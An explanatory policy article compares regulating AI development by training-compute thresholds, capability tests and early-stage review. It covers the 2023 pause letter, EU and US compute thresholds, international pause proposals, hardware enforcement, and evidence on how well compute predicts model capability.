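# Regulating AI development by training scale, by capability or by early-stage review

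## What are the three ways of deciding which AI projects to examine or stop?

Developers train far more AI models than any government could inspect, so a rule about AI development needs a way to decide which projects to examine and which to stop. A regulator can go by the amount of computation used to train a model, by what the trained model can do, or by a review of the project while its developer can still change it. An argument over a letter in March 2023 made the differences between these approaches public.

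### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Other AI research could continue. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

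The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique by Bender, Gebru and colleagues of the drive towards ever larger language models. They rejected the letter in a 2023 reply from the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They argued that the harms come from systems already in use and the companies that build and deploy them, and listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for regulation that would make developers document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cites, made the related point that AI can worsen threats such as nuclear war well before it reaches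 human-level intelligence.

This was partly a dispute between people who worry about future systems and people who worry about present ones. For anyone drafting a rule, the useful disagreement is about where danger comes from. A threshold based on the size of the training run will catch most of the danger if danger grows with size, but it will miss danger that comes from the data, the labour and the uses, because small models can pose that too.

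Each side accepted part of the other's view. The Future of Life Institute's staff granted in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI systems "of any capacity" do harm. Bender and colleagues did think size mattered, because nobody can properly document a dataset that has grown too large. The open letter also quotes OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that the point had come. Both sides therefore had a case for early review from the start, but the call for a pause overshadowed it.

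The wording of the line was also a problem. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The phrase seems to describe ability, but in its FAQs the Future of Life Institute changed it to "larger than GPT-4", treated total training computation as a good proxy for power, and suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold. That made the line measurable in principle, but OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4's training had used, so the institute had to use an outside estimate in its April 2023 policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

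Drawing the line at a named model also singles out the company that built it. The computer scientist Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, denied any such aim. The labs did not stop. The institute's staff saw "no hint of a pause" in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps*, published on 30 May 2023.

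### How developers build a model

Developers first collect enormous quantities of text, images or other material, mostly from public sources, then filter and sort it. They then do pilot runs, training much smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data before they commit money to the large one. During pretraining, the large model works through the full body of data, predicting what comes next, and the training program adjusts it after each batch of errors. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so a falling loss means the model is learning. The developer also saves checkpoints during pretraining, which are copies of the unfinished model that testers can try out.

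In post-training the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills with smaller, chosen sets of examples, with human ratings of its answers, or with practice in using tools. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the computation for fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, at about 1% of pretraining, and at 14% in the highest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. (Their percentages predate the long reinforcement-learning runs of later models, so the share today may be much larger.)

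Staff then use the model inside the company, sometimes for months before release and sometimes without any release. The company can release it as an online service, which it can alter or withdraw, or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are circulating. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, divides this sequence into development and deployment, with deployment beginning when users get access. A powerful model that its developer uses daily but has not released is hard to place in either stage, and a rule that takes effect at deployment could easily miss it.

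### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the error. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those.

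Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the small model needs about 32 chips for a week, and the large one needs about 3,300 chips for ten weeks. Real training runs need more because they fall short of the rated speed.

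Laws and proposals repeatedly use two thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it. The 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is 63% of the lower threshold and 6% of the higher. Its developer would cross the lower threshold by training it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The lower threshold is almost 1,700 times the small model's training compute, so no plausible change to either threshold would cover that model.

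C doesn't depend on what the tokens contain or what the model is for. For the same N and D, training on novels gives the same C as training on viral genomes. But the developer chooses N and D before training starts, and so can report a fair estimate of C before there is a model to test.

### Three approaches

A scale-based pause halts or bans training runs that use more than a set amount of compute or exceed the size of a named model. The 2023 letter is the best-known example, at least as the institute interpreted it in the FAQs.

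Under a capability threshold, predefined duties or limits apply once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack unaided. Several AI companies already test their own models for such abilities. The results depend on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance.

Early-stage review means examining a project's purpose, data, training plan and first results before training ends. Bender and colleagues described much of what such a review would cover in 2021. They wanted researchers to budget for documentation at the start, record why they chose their data, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They wanted this done early partly because people who are already committed to an idea are less likely to change course when evidence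 of harm turns up. Under their proposal, researchers would examine their own plans, so a legal rule would have to add an outside reviewer with some power to act on the findings.

### Trigger, response and timing

A "scale-based pause" combines two decisions. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, here the size of the training run. The response is what the rule then requires, here a halt. A legislature can accept the trigger and choose a different response.

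Heim and Koessler make the separation explicit with five questions for lawmakers: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric tracks those models' features, what threshold to set for it, and which requirements to apply above that threshold. They think a crude metric should carry light requirements and that heavier ones need a metric closer to the actual risk. Because they regard compute as a "very crude proxy", they would mostly use it to trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, the results of which would determine the protective measures the developer must take.

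The Future of Life Institute moved in a similar direction within weeks of its own letter. Its April 2023 brief recommends that governments require developers to complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of computing power. Scale is still the trigger, but a developer who completes the assessment can go ahead. *Coordinated Pausing*, by contrast, proposes that all frontier AI developers (those working at or near the highest capability of the time) pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. So a person can support either pauses or a compute trigger without supporting both.

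A regulatory response also determines who has the burden of proof. *Taking control* (2023) argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as is standard in other high-risk sectors. If regulators had the burden instead, they would have to let a project they suspected run until there was evidence against it.

Early-stage review fits this three-way division less neatly than training scale or capability, because a separate rule must first select the projects to review. That rule could depend on a project's planned compute, the kind of data it uses or its stated purpose, or it could require every project of a certain type to file a plan. The review can then reveal further reasons to examine or stop a project, such as a dataset full of pathogen sequences or a worrying result in a pilot run.

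The three triggers become visible at different times. A developer can estimate compute from the training plan. A reviewer can read that plan and inspect the data before pretraining begins, and can look at pilot results soon after they arrive. Developers and reviewers can test for a capability only once there is a model, which means at a checkpoint at the earliest, and later still for abilities that depend on post-training. By then the developer has spent much of the money, and the weights exist and someone could steal them. A capability threshold can govern what happens next to a model, including whether training continues, but it cannot prevent the training that produced the capability. For this reason, Heim and Koessler hold that an initial filter has to rest on something measurable early and easily, which in their view currently rules out capability tests for that purpose.

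### Missed cases and needless cases

Every trigger misses some dangerous projects (missed cases) and catches some harmless ones (needless cases).

Any high compute threshold would miss MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool for designing molecules. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that when researchers had it look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known biochemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs cite a 2022 demonstration of this kind as grounds for alarm about AI, but a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have applied to it.

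GPT-4 may be an example of the opposite error. Outside estimates put its training compute above 10^25 FLOP, but *Coordinated Pausing* reports that the testing group ARC Evals examined a version before release and concluded that it lacked the dangerous capabilities they were looking for. On that evidence, banning models above 10^25 FLOP would be needless and expensive in GPT-4's case, whereas requiring a round of testing would cost only as much as the tests. Counting a threshold's errors is therefore of little use without knowing what happens to a model that crosses it.

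Raising a compute threshold lets more dangerous projects go unexamined, while lowering it brings in more harmless ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts only two models that had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written, so a threshold that low would give a regulator too many harmless projects to examine. Capability testing can also fail to reveal an ability that a model has, and an early-stage reviewer reading a plan can overlook one that nobody foresaw.

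Which cases a rule misses also depends on which harms it is meant to prevent. To the DAIR Institute's critics in the 2023 dispute, a threshold at GPT-4 misses nearly everything that matters. Heim and Koessler would answer that a compute threshold should address only large-scale harm from general-purpose models. They leave discrimination in hiring or education mainly to rules on how people use AI, and copyright and privacy to rules on all general-purpose models, whatever their size. This division is reasonable, provided that a legislature passes the other rules.

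## Why do laws and pause proposals use training compute, and where do they draw the line?

The EU and California both use training compute to identify AI models that need extra scrutiny. Most people who want to ban the largest training runs would also define the ban by compute. Many of their reasons are the same, but they use the thresholds differently. The thresholds in their laws and proposals range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

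### The case for compute

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) grants that regulating by capability would be more direct. Governments use compute instead because they can apply it before training, when there is no model to test.

Training compute is a useful stand-in for danger only if it roughly tracks danger. To link the two, Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss. More compute tends to lower loss, lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to raise the risk, though each of these tendencies has exceptions. The risk rises because people can misuse more of the model's skills, and because more people come to depend on it, so its failures do more harm.

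Compute is also easier to measure than ability or risk. There is no standard way to count it, but Heim and Koessler don't think this matters much as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% error equals less than two months of growth.

Sources disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Long reinforcement-learning runs have since weakened the case for excluding post-training.

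A developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model, which is part of what the rule is meant to achieve. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways around this: fine-tuning, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and spreading a run across several providers so that no single one sees the total.

Outsiders can check compute more easily than they can check an algorithm or an idea. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and with what network and power, for billing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Regulators have so far made little use of this advantage. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the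 UK all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

Finally, compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts anyone who can't afford much of it. Belfield expects rules on frontier training to concern five to ten of the largest companies, each of which can manage such a run only once or twice a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a high threshold also spares universities and individual researchers. A fixed threshold protects fewer developers over time, because cheaper chips let smaller firms reach it.

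Some in the industry supported the idea early on. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes a May 2023 post in which OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold of capability "or resources like compute" as a starting point for governing superintelligence. That month, Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best option then available for deciding which models to regulate.

### The argument from unknown dangers

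These arguments would justify using compute until something better comes along, but some advocates of a pause argue that capability tests could not replace it even if they improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from a long record of flights and a known list of failures. AI has no such record or list. Testers look for dangerous capabilities they have thought of, so a model can pass every test and still fail in a way that nobody anticipated. They conclude that it is safer to stop training at a crude compute limit, early enough that the unknown capability never appears.

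The argument works against treating clean test results as proof of safety, but it is weaker as a guide to where the limit should be. If nobody knows which dangers are coming, nobody knows that they begin above 10^25 FLOP, and some could appear in a smaller model. Any fixed limit also goes out of date, because training methods improve and the same compute produces more capable models each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues deal with these problems partly by using tests again, this time to adjust the limit. They would have an expert panel lower it whenever a broad set of capability tests showed that a model matched earlier performance with less compute, and they would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

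The limit still depends on the quality of capability testing, though less directly. But measuring whether models in general are getting more capable per unit of compute is easier than certifying that one particular model has no hidden dangers.

### The lines in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute. These duties began to apply in August 2025,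 and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The Commission uses a much lower figure to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicator of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The indicator can be wrong in a given case. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, because it can do little else. The 1-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example used 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about one-seventeenth of the indicator.

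Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold.

The one-third rule sets a high threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use more than 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning would take 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's typical 1% of training compute, and 8.8 × 10^23 at their high case of 14%. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, or remove its safeguards, without becoming its provider under this rule. That is probably tolerable if the aim is to avoid burdening thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers, but other rules would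 have to cover the riskier modifications.

### The lines in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report this to the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. The drafters evidently thought that a specialised biological model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute, which implies that the right threshold depends on the training data. The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

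The figure of 10^26 survived in state law. California's legislature first tried to adopt it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that the final text added a condition that the compute had cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

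California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

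New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. If training gets cheaper and a small firm crosses 10^26, the revenue test will spare it the full set of duties. Belfield and others had hoped that a compute threshold alone would spare small firms.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would rely even less on compute. It would turn the approach of SB 53 and RAISE into federal law and permanently override the states. According to thezvi's July 2026 commentary *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large amounts of revenue and AI spending. These amounts are easier to audit than FLOP, but they are less informative about any particular model, and a wealthy company's harmless project would count the same as its most dangerous one.

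None of the laws in force bans a model because of its training compute. A company that crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe or 10^26 FLOP in California can keep training if it does the required paperwork, testing and risk management.

### The limits in pause proposals

Proposals for an international pause would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a typical regime. Governments would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centres, and restrict research that could undermine the limit, such as work on training across many scattered sites. *The Closing Window* would let people go on using existing models because it doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, a limit on training would come too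 late, and governments would have to monitor the model's use as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats restricting training and restricting use as separate capacities, and expects compute thresholds to help mainly with restricting training.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four give figures. These are Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, which Koopmanschap co-wrote; a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Three of the four also limit or monitor a computing cluster's size or its speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), because a fast cluster could exceed a limit on total compute before anyone noticed.

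| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring from 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
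| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore ban training another model with that much compute, while the other two proposals would require a licence.

In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them would perform about 10^27 operations in four months. Real runs fall short of the rated speed and newer chips exceed it, so this total could be several times too high or too low. It suggests that a ban starting at 10^27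 operations would freeze training at roughly the level of late 2026, while one starting at 10^24 would push it back to before GPT-4.

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten list these limits without explaining why they differ. Part of the reason is that they are different kinds of limit. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would let a regulator refuse a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would begin their ban. If the regulator were strict, the proposals would have much the same effect. The upper limit of 10^27 FLOP is the level above which no regulator would be allowed to approve a run.

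The spread between the thresholds also looks larger than it is because training compute grows so quickly. At a fourfold increase each year, the largest training runs grow a thousandfold in about five years. The thresholds therefore differ by about five years of progress at that rate, which is a lot, but perhaps not surprising when people are guessing where an unprecedented danger begins.

People also disagree about how far below dangerous capabilities to set the limit. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a wide margin. Each generation of models helps researchers build the next one faster, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. If the world pauses close to a dangerous capability, a government or company that breaks the agreement could reach it quickly, leaving everyone else little time to react.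 A pause meant to last many years also needs a wider margin because training methods will keep improving unless governments manage to restrict the research.

The argument for a higher limit is that a low one is hard to enforce, because small facilities are hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a facility must be for inspectors to notice it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which analysts can spot in satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. The figure of 10,000 depends on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule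 out even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP can concentrate on large industrial sites, while inspectors enforcing 10^24 also have to look for clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^19 operations per second. They would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, about 12 days to reach 10^25, and 28 hours to reach 10^24. A hundred chips would pass 10^24 in under four months. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

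This is presumably why the draft treaty would start monitoring at 16 chips, which would need about two years to reach 10^24. The cluster limits in the other proposals have a similar effect. A cluster running at *A Narrow Path*'s maximum speed would take about three years to reach the banned level of total compute, and one at *Keep the Future Human*'s maximum would take about four months.

Governments have some prospect of enforcing even low limits. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work about as well under a low limit as a high one. Existing chips are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, public information links 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the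 rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

The limit an author chooses therefore depends largely on which failure they fear most. Someone who expects a rival state to cheat, and the last steps to dangerous AI to be quick, will want a limit far below the point of danger, while someone who doubts that inspectors could find all the small clusters will prefer a higher limit that inspectors can enforce. These judgements are as much about politics and intelligence work as about AI, so better measurements of models wouldn't settle them.

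### Limiting chips instead of training runs

A limit on training runs leaves the hardware in place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and points out that their stock of computing power can keep growing while both sides comply. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a side that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. How long cooperation lasts in the model depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost keeps cooperation going until almost the 32nd month, and doubling it prevents cooperation from the beginning. The exact month depends on the assumptions, but any pause that permits unlimited growth in chips that can train models seems likely to become more fragile over time.

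One response is to build the limit into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tamper-proof counters that would halt a chip after a set number of operations. Ansari is cautious about this. Nvidia's H100s already contain operation counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become widespread enough, so a pause that began in 2027 could not rely on them.

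In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". It would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips designed for inference, which means running an existing model. In Mint, three of the researchers give the example of a chip with an approved model's architecture and weights built into the circuits. Training adjusts a model's weights, so a chip with fixed weights is of little use for it. Such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. The researchers expect this objection to fade once new frontier models are on hold. Factories would then gradually replace the training-capable chips with inference-only ones.

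The authors think a pause of this kind could last ten years or more. Their argument relies on the same concentrated supply chain that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German supplier for its mirrors.

They also argue that only very large violations matter. The proposal doesn't try to detect someone training a small model on a single computer, which would be impossible. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the violator would have to convince inspectors throughout that the chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If that is true, secret Chinese competition at that scale is hard to imagine in the near term.

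The plan has serious practical difficulties, and its authors name several. Governments would need a fairly complete census of existing training-capable chips, and a way to verify that nobody was training on them until replacements arrived. Chip factories would need strict monitoring. The companies that owned the approved models would have a protected monopoly unless regulators restrained them. The US and China would both have to want the pause, though they wouldn't have to trust each other. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part. The plan would also allow some training in internationally governed "scientific preserves", so somebody would have to decide which projects could use them.

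The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stopgap that would have a similar effect without new chips. The US government could require AI companies to spend all of their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for improving their models. Like the hardwired pause, this needs no FLOP figure for individual training runs. It is quicker to start and easier to reverse, but it depends on continuous inspection, whereas a chip that can't train remains unable to train after inspections stop.

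American export controls also limit chips, but for a different purpose. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) describes a rule from November 2026 under which data centres need a US licence to rent computing power to Chinese clients above a certain threshold. The rule depends on who rents the computing power, not on a model's training compute or capabilities.

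### Filter and ceiling

Most laws with a compute threshold use it as a filter. Developers who cross it face questions, tests and duties, and the answers determine what happens next. Pause proposals use it as a ceiling that developers are forbidden to cross. People who argue about "compute thresholds" often don't make clear which of these they mean.

In 2024 Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is supposed to do. They argue that if a threshold only selects models for a closer look, a poor proxy may be good enough, because the closer look can correct the mistake. Hooker's criticism is much more damaging to a ceiling, because a ban stops a harmless model before anyone can find out that it is harmless.

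If governments can't detect secret training runs in rival countries, a treaty banning such runs is nearly unworkable, because each side will suspect the other of cheating. That problem matters much less for California's reporting rules, which apply to well-known companies with customers, employees and lawyers. But people who think capability tests are unreliable have reason to distrust a filter, because a filter leaves the decision to those tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a ceiling for this reason.

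Compute thresholds that trigger review and caps on training compute both miss dangerous models that fall below them. If the review threshold is lowered, regulators have to examine more harmless projects. Lowering a cap forbids more useful work and requires inspectors to find smaller facilities.

Some proposals blur the distinction between a filter and a ceiling. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* use a lower compute figure as a filter for licensing and a higher one as a ceiling, above which a ban applies. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger some protective measures in advance, as long as the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary. That comes close to a temporary ceiling with the burden of proof on the developer. A legislature could also start with a filter and add a ceiling later. The filter would probably make the second step easier, because the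 legislature would already know who was training large models and how much compute they used.

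## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Filters and ceilings both rely on the assumption that a model trained with more compute is likely to be more capable. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the best-known case that this assumption is too weak to base laws on. Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, at the time. Evidence published since then supports much of what she wrote about individual models, but it is weaker evidence against using compute to decide which models to examine first.

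### Hooker's argument

Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Some of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Over two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

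These comparisons rank models by parameters, not training compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much as one with 176 billion if it processes 22 times as many tokens. Some of the small models' success may therefore come from developers using compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters.

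Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict loss, but a legislator wants to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Hooker reports that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models, then extend them well beyond the data. She found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other threshold.

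Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not show how risky it is. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training, and some harms appear in models far below either threshold. Hooker also notes that one biological model used six times the compute of the revoked US order's special threshold of 10^23 without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones. A developer could have avoided that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, warns that companies may try to stay under a threshold instead of reducing risk.

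### A direct test

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well pretraining compute predicts scores on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They used results from about 7,000 models and checkpoints dating from 2022 to 2026. From the older models, they fitted a curve that estimates a score near the top of what models had achieved with each amount of compute. They then checked the curve against newer models.

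On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models that stayed within the old curve differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning the curve kept rising, so each generation of models could reach a higher top score with the same pretraining compute.

A regulator choosing which models to examine needs to know roughly how capable a model of a given size could be, so a near-top score is more useful than an average. Pretraining compute seems to predict near-top scores fairly well for many skills, but maths is an exception. This is worrying because some dangerous skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, also depend on long chains of reasoning, so compute may predict them poorly too.

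### Better algorithms and data

Better training methods and cleaner data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If the requirement falls g-fold a year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₀ / g^t after t years. It falls tenfold in this many years:

t = ln 10 / ln g

The published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60.

The lowest comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard collections of text. They started from a common scaling law:

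L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then treated better methods as increasing a model's effective parameters and data, with both effects growing exponentially over time. Their best estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That makes g about 2.7, which people usually round to 3, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

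Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included newer models by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. In their model, capability equals k × ln F + b, where F is training compute and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. This makes g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, largely because they estimated k from only twelve models. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead, they estimated g at 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

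The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that had reached that level with the least compute to date. The median rate across levels is 16× per year, and an average using the author's subjective weights is 60×. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, agreed in an online discussion that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. The higher figures may still be inflated, because newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks or trained them on leaked test questions.

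| g | Source of the estimate | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^25 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
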